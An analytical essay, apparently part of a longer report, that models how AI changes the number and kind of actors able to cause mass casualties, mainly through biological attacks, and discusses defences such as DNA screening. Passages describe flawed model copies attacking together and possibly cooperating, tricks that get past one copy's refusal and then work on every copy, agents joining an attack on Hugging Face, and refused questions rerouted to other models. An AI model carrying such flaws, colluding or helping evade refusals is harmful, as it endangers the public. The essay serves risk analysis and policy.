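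Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the virologist's abilities without the virologist's reasons for restraint. In Sotos's terms, both *E* and *P* would then rise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 experts are each able to end civilization, that each has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so in any year, and that AI gives a million other people the same ability.

| Yearly probability for each newly capable person | Increase in the number of actors | Increase in the yearly number of expected attacks |
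|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million, a tenth of the experts' | About 100-fold | 11-fold |
| 1 in 10 million, the same as the experts' | About 100-fold | About 100-fold |
| 1 in a million, ten times the experts' | About 100-fold | About 1,000-fold |

Righetti's risk model resembles the top row, because he assumed that science graduates attempt biological attacks at a tenth of the rate of trained biologists. Amodei's argument leads to the bottom row. No data can yet settle which row is right. If unskilled people rarely attempt attacks, it may be because they aren't interested or because they know they would fail, and AI would change only the second reason.

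Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people may not use the ability even if they have it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, does not fit the military fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at a chosen group. It might also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience even with an AI system to guide them. He adds that mass murderers follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, although no new technology caused the change.

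In his reply, Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on". A fashion can change without warning. Ideological terrorists are often willing to spend years on a plot, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. Progress in biology may also make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would give some attackers a new motive. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as the ability becomes widespread, but he sees a serious risk that someone among millions of people will carry out a major one within a few years.

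Amodei also writes that a motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once", which would be true if every attempt succeeded. But Aum Shinrikyo had such a motive and still failed with biological weapons, so the motive has to occur in someone who is also able to succeed. An AI system can supply knowledge, but its user still needs the discipline to work in secret and continue after failures.

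The evidence so far suggests that AI has weakened the link between ability and discipline in biology but has not broken it. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might double or triple a person's chance of success in some areas. The laboratory trial with novices, which used models from the same period, is compatible with a doubling on a typical task but makes a tripling unlikely. The link is weaker in cybercrime, where people with basic skills have already used AI to produce working attack software. But most of them wanted money, and extortionists have reasons to keep their victims in business.

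### Counting copies of an AI system

Sotos allows AI systems to count towards *E* as actors in their own right if they have the means to end civilization. No AI system of 2026 is known to have those means, so for now they add nothing to *E*. Later systems would be hard to count because a company can run a million copies of one model, all with the same trained parameters and therefore much the same dispositions.

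Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw. If it does, each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching a catastrophic attack in a year. Otherwise, no copy ever attacks. Averaged over both cases, each copy has a one in a million chance of attacking in a year. A million independent actors with that probability would have a 63% chance of at least one attack. A million copies of the model would have only about a 1% chance, because either all of them have the flaw or none do.

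Adding copies therefore hardly changes the risk. Ten million copies of this model would still pose a risk of about 1%. Developers can also learn about every copy by testing a few, which is impossible with people. If they find the flaw, they can correct it in every copy.

The other consequence is that failures would happen together. If the model has the flaw, its copies would attempt about 100 attacks in the first year, and defences that can cope with one attacker may not cope with so many. The copies might also cooperate, since they would all have the same flaw.

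The number of different models therefore matters more than the number of copies. If companies released 50 models and each had an independent 1% chance of such a flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be about 39%. Developers use similar data and training methods, so their models may share flaws too. That would make it less likely that at least one model is flawed, but more likely that several are.

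In practice, copies of an AI model do not all behave alike, because they receive different instructions and chance affects their output. In the attack on Hugging Face, many of the agents that had exchanged messages did not join in. But those that did were not independent, because they came from the same family of models and read one another's messages. So a million copies should count as more than one actor, but far fewer than a million.

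*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a similar argument to Sotos's about advanced AI. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access for people to lose control of it. Only a trigger is then missing, which could be misalignment (the system pursues aims its developers did not intend) or a malfunction. In the paper's analysis, only a small minority of possible paths stay safe for as long as the system is in service.

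As with Sotos's model, this conclusion holds only if the yearly chance of a trigger does not fall towards zero as developers learn to build safer systems. The number of copies also matters more for some triggers than for others. Misalignment that arises in training is present in every copy, so it counts roughly once per model. A malfunction caused by a damaged machine may affect a single copy, so such malfunctions will happen more often when more copies are running.

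Copies of a model share the same dispositions, which also matters when people use them to cause harm. A plotter who needs ten human helpers can keep asking until ten people agree, but if a model reliably refuses to help, asking another copy is useless. However, a trick that gets past one copy's refusal will usually work on the others, and whoever finds it can share it, which could add thousands of people to *E* in a day.

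## Whether many weak actors or a few strong ones pose the greater danger

Sotos's formula treats every capable actor alike, but real actors differ greatly in skill, money and organization, and weak ones far outnumber strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled whether weak or strong actors are more likely to carry out a biological attack. Their subtitle names biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments as candidates.

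### The risk chain model

In Sandberg and Nelson's model, an actor has to pass *N* steps in a row, from the first intention to the release of a biological agent. They assume that actors' power follows a power law, as the death tolls of terrorist attacks roughly do, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones. They also assume that the chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for weak actors, climbing steeply in the middle and leveling off near certainty for strong ones.

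The steps are independent, so if *M* actors each make one attempt and each has a chance *p* of passing any given step, the expected number of successful attacks is

*M* × *p*^*N*.

*Who Should We Fear More* reports that when an attack takes many steps, the likely perpetrator is powerful, even though weak actors are far more common. Each extra step stops most of the weak actors who have got that far, but few of the strong ones. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly overtake strong ones as the likely perpetrators. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors the most.

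The first two results are easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose ten states each have a 90% chance of passing any given step, a million amateurs each have a 10% chance, and everyone makes one attempt.

| Steps | Expected successes by states | Expected successes by amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 100 |

With six steps, the states succeed more often, although there are 100,000 amateurs for every state. Removing one step puts the amateurs ahead.

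A technology can have the same effect without removing any step. If it doubles the amateurs' chance at each of the six steps, from 10% to 20%, their expected successes rise from 1 to 64. Raising their chance at just three of the steps from 10% to about 22% helps them as much as removing one step. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses this result to argue that an AI model can add to biological risk by making several steps easier, even if it can't get anyone through all of them. ESM3 designs proteins, and the paper's judgements about which of seven steps it makes easier are subjective.

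The doubling has much less effect if one step stays very hard. Suppose the amateurs have a 20% chance of completing each of five steps but only a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the sixth. A million attempts would then produce about 0.3 successes on average.

### What the number of steps leaves out

A hard step may be less of an obstacle than it looks because an actor may have several routes past it, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who can try them all has a nearly 1% chance. If all the amateurs did so, their expected number of successes would rise from 0.3 to about 3. An analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the risk. But few amateurs would have the resources to try ten routes, so alternatives may help strong actors more.

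The number of steps also depends partly on how researchers divide up an attack, and they have divided a biological attack into five, six and seven. Splitting one step into two doesn't make the attack harder, but in the example, adding a step with a fixed 10% chance of success cuts the amateurs' successes to a tenth. The model can show how a change in the chain would shift the balance between actors. To show whether many weak actors or a few strong ones pose the greater danger now, it would need measured chances of success at each step, and nobody has measured these for a real attack.

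The example also leaves out actors between these two classes, such as trained scientists and organized groups. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each with an even chance at every step. With six steps, they would succeed about 16 times, more than the states and the amateurs combined. With five steps, they would succeed about 31 times and still lead. The amateurs overtake them only when the number of steps falls to four.

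A power law fills in the whole range. For a simple version, again with invented curves, suppose that the number of actors with at least a given power halves whenever that power doubles. Let an actor with power *x* pass each step with probability *x* ÷ (1 + *x*), so that an actor with a power of 1 has an even chance. If the weakest actors have a power of 0.01, then 99% of all actors have less than an even chance at each step. For two or more steps, this majority accounts for a share of the successful attacks very close to

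(1/2)^(*N* − 1).

| Steps | Share of successful attacks by the weakest 99% of actors |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 2 | About half |
| 1 | 85% |

Weak actors overtake strong ones as the greater danger more gradually here than in the two-class example, because there is always somebody slightly stronger or weaker. A different power law would move the crossover point.

The model counts attacks rather than deaths, so the likeliest attacker isn't necessarily the most dangerous. In the five-step example, the amateurs succeed 10 times and the states 5.9 times. If a state's attack killed ten times as many people as an amateur's, the states would cause nearly six times as many deaths despite succeeding less often. This difference in deaths per attack matters most for weapons whose effect depends on how much an attacker can make and deliver, but a contagious disease could kill as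 many people if an amateur released it as if a state did.

### Who would try

So far we have assumed that every actor makes one attempt, as if a government and a million amateurs were all equally willing to try. In the next table, each state has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an attempt in a given year. Each amateur has either ten times that chance (1 in 1,000) or a hundredth of it (1 in 1 million).

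| Steps | States, 1 in 10,000 a year | Amateurs, 1 in 1,000 a year | Amateurs, 1 in a million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.3 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 10,000 | 10 |

*Expected successful attacks in 10,000 years, with invented numbers.*

The willing amateurs lead the states even with six steps, but the unwilling ones don't overtake the states until only three steps are left. So someone who knew exactly how hard an attack was could still be wrong about who would carry it out.

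States have strong reasons not to use biological weapons. Their enemies know where they are and can retaliate, a contagious weapon could spread to their own people, and they have easier ways to fight a war. But deterrence works only against deliberate attacks. An accident caused the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, and a programme that makes a contagious agent could start an epidemic in the same way.

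Righetti's estimates for three kinds of people give a rough idea of how the danger might shift among them as AI improves. The shares below come from multiplying his central estimates of the number of people of each kind, the fraction who could make a virus in a laboratory, and the fraction who would try in a year. The shares don't account for the chance that the police or anyone else would stop these people.

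| | Number of people | Could make a virus, before and after the rise in AI ability | Share of yearly attempts by people with the skill, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, then 40% | 53%, then 9% |
| Bachelor's degrees in science or engineering | 20 million | 1%, then 11% | 35%, then 69% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, then 1% | 12%, then 21% |

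In Righetti's calculation, once AI can coach people without doctorates, skilled attempts rise from about one in 60 years to one in five, mostly because so many graduates gain the skill. Attempts by people with doctorates double, but their share of the total falls from about half to about a tenth. This is the overtaking that Sandberg and Nelson describe, provided that AI helps novices as much as it does in Righetti's scenario. Righetti says that state programmes need a separate analysis, so his figures can't show whether individuals pose more danger than governments.

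Individuals also differ in power. At a National Academies discussion of biological threats, participants distinguished insiders, who already have materials, knowledge and skills, from lone actors, who may lack all three. They also worried about people who join a laboratory to misuse it. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, that attack came from an insider.

### Montague's objection

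Michael Montague, who put the number of Americans able to misuse a virus at 40 to 70, argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that one step is so much harder than the others that weak actors hardly matter.

Montague's argument concerns engineered agents that could cause a global catastrophe, which would have to spread over large areas and be new to the people defending against them. He says that how an organism spreads depends overwhelmingly on its surroundings, including the bodies and behaviour of the people it infects, so nobody can work it out from the design alone. His example is Covid-19, which spread so well largely because people without symptoms passed it on. No single gene among the virus's 25 or so explains that. The developer of a new agent would need to test how it spreads and repeat the tests after every change. Montague estimates that this testing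 is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps.

He thinks more intelligence would not solve the problem because the necessary data is missing. He compares it to the equation *Y* = *X* + 7, which even a skilled mathematician cannot solve without knowing *X* or *Y*.

If he is right, the states account for a much larger share of the expected successes in the example. Suppose the amateurs' chance at the sixth step is ten thousand times lower than at the others, or 1 in 100,000, and the states' chance is 10%. A million amateurs would then have 0.0001 expected successes and ten states would have 0.59, almost 6,000 times as many. This is only one way to read his figure, because difficulty isn't the same as probability.

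Montague presents his conclusion as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who, he says, argued that weak actors as a class pose most of the danger. Their abstract is more conditional, with the powerful actor the likely perpetrator when there are many steps and the weak ones becoming likelier only as the steps become fewer. Montague also acknowledges their warning that one very hard step might change the answer. His paper therefore disputes the numbers used in their model more than the model itself.

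Montague's claim is plausible, but his estimate of the difficulty rests on reasoning, since he acknowledges that there are no data on what it takes to produce such weapons. It also doesn't apply to known diseases, which have already spread naturally. Montague replies that defenders would understand a known disease too. If smallpox returned, for example, doctors would have vaccines and would recognize the emergency from the first correctly diagnosed case. His reply is somewhat reassuring about the risk to civilization, but much less so about an attack that kills several thousand people before the response works.

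Somebody else might also do the hard step for an attacker. If researchers published the identity of a virus able to cause a pandemic, as Esvelt fears, the attacker would have at least part of the knowledge that Montague expects to be out of reach. How much this weakens Montague's argument depends on how well laboratory research can predict what a virus would do outside the laboratory, and he thinks it predicts very little.

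Montague expects the most relevant attackers to be ideological groups large enough to pay for a biological weapons programme, small enough to escape notice and hostile enough to want one. He considers individuals and very small organizations less relevant because they can't afford the testing, and states because they mostly avoid such weapons. His examples are Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneesh commune in Oregon, whose members gave 751 people food poisoning in 1984. These cases show that some groups of this size have had the motive, but they don't show the ability, since neither group came close to producing the kind of agent he describes.

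He also distinguishes the people who develop a weapon from those who use it. A small group that receives a weapon from a state is only as powerful as that state, so judging the threat by counting the attackers would make a strong actor look like a weak one.

### Lone attackers, groups and states

A writer who posts as ASB takes the opposite view in a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people looking for the most effective ways to do good. ASB considers biological catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity. Leaving aside attacks by AI systems, ASB divides the risk as follows.

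| Source | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and other non-state attackers | 80% | 65% to 95% |
| State weapons programmes | 15% | 5% to 25% |
| Accidents by well-intentioned scientists | 5% | 1% to 10% |

In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, ASB gives a broadly similar breakdown, with less confidence, for any biological catastrophe that kills more than 100 million people.

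ASB argues that biological terrorism has been rare and weak mainly because the technology was too hard, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. States are less likely to release a contagious weapon on purpose, and more than 80% of the risk that ASB assigns to them comes from accidental or unauthorized releases. ASB says its numbers rest largely on intuition and shouldn't be taken literally. They are also shares of the total risk and don't measure its size. AI systems that act as attackers themselves would be a fourth source of risk, which ASB says might come to exceed the other three.

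Montague and ASB agree that states have little wish to start a pandemic and that an accidental catastrophe is unlikely. They disagree about how far an attacker with few resources could get, so they favor different policies. ASB calls for suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and for AI companies to strengthen their safeguards, because these measures hinder people with few resources. Montague expects such controls to achieve little, since any group that could afford the hard step could easily get round them. He would rather have intelligence agencies look for the large projects that the hard step requires.

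Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that people working on AI safety have focused too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist", and that threats from states and terrorist groups get too little scrutiny. Rebecca Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the US military that deals with weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson co-authored the risk chain model.

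Hersman and Nelson also object to treating a model's ability to help with a pandemic virus as a measure of its ability to help with other weapons. Chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread between people require different skills, so a model could do badly on a virology test and still help with one of them. They want separate tests for each. AI companies can't design these tests well alone, because they lack classified information about what hostile states and groups are trying to do. Governments can't see how suspicious users behave on the companies' systems.

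Their article opens with a story from 2023, when Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a meeting with officials next to the White House. The tubes contained ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if combined correctly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. But Casagrande was an expert, and he still had to combine the ingredients, which was the hard part. The story is better evidence of what AI can offer a skilled person than of what it can offer a lone amateur.

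The complaint about neglect was fair when they made it in February 2026. The most careful laboratory trial tested novices, and Righetti modelled very small groups, although Anthropic and OpenAI already had separate thresholds for help to experts. The neglect has lessened somewhat since Anthropic published its cases of state-linked scientists in September.

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni argues that both weak and strong attackers are unlikely. He asks why an angry loner would attempt a biological weapon instead of buying a rifle, and why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would need AI to invent a new agent when old ones would work. He also challenges those who worry about terrorist groups to name one that has such a goal today.

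Mauroni grants that an unrestricted AI model could help with three of the five requirements that the biosecurity researcher Milton Leitenberg set out in 2005. The other two, getting a suitable strain and spreading it effectively, would remain big obstacles. How much protection they give depends on how likely an attacker is to overcome them. If AI guaranteed success at the three it could help with, and each remaining step had a 10% chance of success, a million attempts would still produce 10,000 successes on average. If each remaining step had a 1 in 1,000 chance, a million attempts would produce an average of one success.

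His challenge about motives is harder to answer in public. Hersman and Nelson name no group or state that is planning such an attack with AI, and any government that knew of one would probably keep it secret. A list of today's groups would not answer it either, because groups can change quickly. Aum Shinrikyo went from a yoga studio to a weapons programme in about six years.

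## Whether defenders and states gain more than attackers

How much harm an actor can cause depends on the defences it faces, so a new defence can reduce the number of capable actors even if nobody loses a skill. Suppose 100,000 people could each start an outbreak that would kill 10,000 people. If hospitals learned to contain such outbreaks before they killed 500, none of the 100,000 could still cause mass harm this way. Hijackers lost a similar ability when airliners were fitted with reinforced cockpit doors after 2001.

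The number of people able to cause mass harm can also rise because a defence lapses. Governments had ended routine smallpox vaccination by the early 1980s, after the disease disappeared, and most people alive today have never had the vaccine. A smallpox attack could therefore do more harm now than in 1970.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" to mean measures that reduce the harm from an AI capability without stopping its spread. The paper recommends adaptation alongside controls on the technology, because controls also block useful work and become less practical as more companies develop advanced AI.

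### How the balance changes as both sides invest

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to cause a harm compared with how hard it is to prevent or limit it. Scholars of war first applied the idea to invasions. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

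That ratio can change when both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same. A wall along half a border does little good, because attackers go round it, but a defender who can afford twice as much wall leaves no gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, apply this reasoning to flaws in software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. Each side finds flaws at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then expect to have

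*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

flaws that the defender has missed. For a program with 100 flaws, and two sides that are equally good at finding them, the formula gives these results.

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, who misses fewer and fewer of them. The defender does better still if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if they used the same AI model.

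Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, about 20 of 100 missiles will get past 100 interceptors, and about 200 of 1,000 will get past 1,000. Adding more interceptors can't close every gap, because they would start to get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think a swarm of defending drones might close every gap, since drones can hover around a potential target and take on several attackers in turn.

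The answer matters for the prediction of "omniviolence", the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for a world in which very few people can kill very many. An essay in the magazine Nautilus uses the word and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines three people sending 10 million tiny armed drones into New York. If a tenth of the drones each killed one person, the three would have killed a million. The calculation leaves out any defence, and the group would first have to buy 10 million armed drones without a government noticing.

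### Software and the speed of repair

AI models can already search for software flaws on a large scale, and can repair some of them. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos as able to find weaknesses in most software. In a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used programs, and repaired 43 of them. Newer models should do better, but the main 2026 tests of hacking ability measured attacks, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

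In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, the software's maker has to write a repair, called a patch, and every user has to install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The NotPetya attack used it again six weeks later.

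Better tools for finding software flaws make late patching more dangerous. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 10 of them at random. On average, an attacker can use 9 flaws against a fully updated computer and 10 against one that nobody has updated. If each side finds 90 instead, the attacker can still use only 9 against the updated computer but 90 against the other. AI could therefore protect companies that patch within days while leaving hospitals and water plants that run old equipment worse off.

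Installing patches faster raises the risk of installing a faulty one, like the CrowdStrike update in 2024. If AI systems can test patches as well as write them, that risk should fall. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to win decisively in the long run if their tools could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduced new ones. Nobody yet knows whether AI will make this possible, since it also helps programmers write more code.

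### Why disease is harder to defend against

Knowledge of biology also helps both attackers and defenders. Chivers cites a Google DeepMind researcher who told the Financial Times that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Defenders are slower to respond to a disease than to a software flaw, because a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to inject it, while a software company can send a patch to a billion devices overnight. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. If infections kept doubling every five days, 1,000 cases would become more than a billion in 100 days.

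Masks and other protective equipment can work sooner, but only if enough people use them. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, and the equipment prevents a share *E* of infections among the people who wear it, the share of the population that must wear it to stop an outbreak from growing is roughly

(1 − 1/*R*) ÷ *E*.

With *R* = 3 and equipment that prevents 80% of infections, about 83% of people would have to wear it. With *R* = 6, even universal use would not be enough without other measures.

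Defenders also have an advantage in stopping outbreaks. An outbreak shrinks once each case leads to fewer than one new case, so a country can stop it without protecting everyone, while a single unpatched computer may be enough to let an intruder into a network. Governments can also stockpile protective equipment that works against diseases nobody has identified yet. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak when it is a tenth of the size gives a country about 17 more days to respond.

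An attacker who wants to make a new disease also has to do slow laboratory work, without the money and staff that governments and drug companies have. Defence against disease lags mainly because governments are reluctant to pay for equipment they may never use. AI can speed up vaccine design, but governments would still have to buy and store masks in advance.

### The adaptation buffer

Defenders have some time to prepare because a dangerous capability usually appears first in a few expensive models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before the capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences.

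Toner thinks permanent controls would fail because any given AI ability keeps getting cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that a small bomb also needed less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

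Toner would use the time to teach infrastructure companies about coming attacks, build the best models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment, monitor diseases more closely and develop treatments that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

When Toner wrote, she thought a task that needed a leading computing cluster could often run on a good laptop within a couple of years. Open-weight models now lag the leading models by only about four to seven months, which is long enough for a software company to fix its main products but not for a government to build a vaccine factory.

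Forecasts can lengthen the buffer. Suppose researchers predict a capability a year before any model has it, an open-weight model matches it five months after it first appears, and attackers need another three months to learn to use it. Defenders then have 20 months to prepare. If nobody predicts the capability and attackers can use it immediately, defenders have five months. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known viruses. The later laboratory trial with novices did not demonstrate such help, so in that field the warning may have come early enough to be useful.

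Toner doubts that the buffer will always be long enough. Several threats could arrive together, or someone could find a way to greatly improve the hacking ability of models that people have already downloaded, which would leave no buffer. Some people reply that defenders can always use a newer model than attackers have. She thinks this will help in some cases, but a hospital that can't install a patch gains little from a model that writes better patches.

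### Restricted release and safeguards

Developers can lengthen the buffer by limiting who may use a new model. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect that restricting access to some capabilities will become increasingly necessary. Toner also supports such delays, as long as they aren't treated as a permanent solution. Anderljung also co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, and the two positions are compatible if society uses the delay from restrictions to adapt.

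Permanent restrictions would be far more demanding. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, enforcing limits on nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Enforcement was possible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. A trained AI model is a computer file that people can copy without any rare material.

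Governments could require a licence before a company releases a powerful model. Writers for the legal and security publication Lawfare accept that some government review will probably be necessary, but doubt that a process with unknown standards and uncertain legal authority would make anyone safer. They add that rules about release miss the dangers of models that companies use internally. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this point, because it came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

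Safeguards in a released model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, let a company serve honest customers while hindering people who would misuse the model. But they protect the public only as well as the safeguards on the least restrictive model of similar ability. Stricter filters at Anthropic would not have helped in the chikungunya case, because the scientists' platform began sending refused questions to other models.

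### Screening DNA orders

A supplier of synthetic DNA can stop an order no matter which AI model the buyer used. Suppliers screen orders by comparing each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since they formed a consortium in 2009. But *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, by the Washington think tank IFP, cites several tests showing that a determined buyer can still obtain hazardous sequences, because some suppliers screen badly or not at all.

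When only some suppliers screen, screening is less effective than their market share suggests. If suppliers with 80% of the market screened perfectly, they would stop 80% of malicious buyers who chose a supplier at random, but very few of those who looked for one that doesn't screen. This is the main argument for making screening compulsory.

On 4 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking the US Congress to make screening of nucleic acid synthesis mandatory. Executives of DNA companies, Kevin Esvelt and Richard Danzig also signed. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories also want suppliers to keep records, so that investigators can trace an attack to its source even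 if no single order looked suspicious.

The letter calls the evidence about AI and present biological threats "genuinely mixed" and says the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* that the executives were asking for protection from a threat their own technology had helped create. The rules they requested would apply to DNA suppliers, not AI companies, though many suppliers also wanted them.

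Congress had not passed such a law by mid-November. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes one proposal, S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, before the letter. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers.

A White House policy issued on 5 November requires scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The suppliers must use screening software verified by a government institute and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers laboratory machines that make DNA, which must refuse jobs that the software has not authorized. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to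 five years.

The policy is stronger than the one it replaced but doesn't bind private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A lone attacker or a group like Aum Shinrikyo is unlikely to have a federal grant. Such people would still face more obstacles if suppliers screened every customer instead of running two systems, but nothing requires suppliers to do so.

NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, notes that the policy arrived 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order and takes full effect only in October 2027. That is more than two years after the deadline, and an open-weight model takes less than a third of that time to catch up with the best restricted one.

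Rules in one place can also send buyers elsewhere. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, in The Scientist, credits California for considering its own screening bill but warns that people could easily get round a patchwork of state laws. The same is true of national laws. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, hopes that foreign suppliers will adopt screening to keep access to the American market, which would avoid the need for a treaty. That incentive would not affect a supplier that sells only outside the United States.

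### How AI could strengthen states

AI could make individuals more capable of causing harm and still leave them weaker relative to states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 plots a year, each of which would kill 50 people if it succeeded, and that the police stop half of them. The other 50 kill 2,500 people. If AI then makes each plot ten times as deadly but helps the police stop 99% of them, the one plot that succeeds kills 500 people, and the yearly death toll falls by four-fifths.

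States might gain most quickly in surveillance. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informants. AI systems can listen to calls, read messages and compare faces on camera, so a government could watch a much larger population with fewer staff.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human approval, could remove another limit on governments, the need for many people to cooperate. The organizers of the Rwandan genocide depended on a very large number of people to obey them or join in. A government with enough autonomous weapons would need far fewer people to obey it. It could use the weapons to protect its population from armed groups, or to kill part of that population.

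States can also control computing power more easily than software. Toner writes that the clusters used to train leading models may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. A government can find a building of that size, limit exports to it or seize it, but it can't track everyone who owns eight chips. Controlling chips can therefore preserve a lead in the most advanced AI, but it doesn't stop older abilities from spreading. Private companies own most of these clusters, so a state benefits from them only if it can buy or compel the companies' help.

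Others expect individuals to gain more than states. *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, claims that technology is improving individuals' destructive capacity faster than states' ability to defend against it, but offers no measurements of either. The Nautilus essay goes further and suggests that states may become obsolete, since people accept their authority in return for protection. It also concedes that defensive technology may be ahead.

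A state can become better at destroying and controlling people while it becomes worse at protecting them, and the two changes together would be worse for ordinary people than either alone. For example, a government with cameras on every street could crush a protest within minutes and still fail to stop a virus that one person released.

### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom proposes two general ways to make a vulnerable world safe. They would end what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop small groups before they act and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake.

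Preventive policing would mean watching people closely enough, in real time, to stop almost anyone from carrying out an act that nearly everybody condemns. Bostrom thinks that full protection against an easy method of mass destruction would require such surveillance everywhere in the world, in some cases before anybody invented the method. If 5,000 people each tried to destroy a different city and the police stopped 99% of them, 50 cities would still be lost. To bring the expected number of cities lost below one, the police would have to stop more than 99.98%.

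Global governance would deal with dangers from states themselves, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. It would also support policing, because a country that could not or would not watch its people would become a refuge for attackers.

The strongest objection to worldwide surveillance and world government is that they would increase the danger from states, which have killed far more people than terrorists have. Worldwide surveillance would help a tyrant find every opponent, and if a world government became tyrannical, there would be no other states to threaten it or take in refugees. Bostrom recognizes the risk of totalitarian abuse, according to the Nautilus essay.

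Nobody has the numbers needed to tell which danger is greater. Suppose that, without the remedies, attacks by individuals pose a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe and tyranny poses a 0.01% risk. If the remedies cut the risk from individuals to 0.01% but raise the risk of tyranny to 0.2%, the total nearly doubles. If the risk of tyranny rises only to 0.02%, the total falls by almost three-quarters. Bostrom does not claim to have settled the matter, but he argues that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

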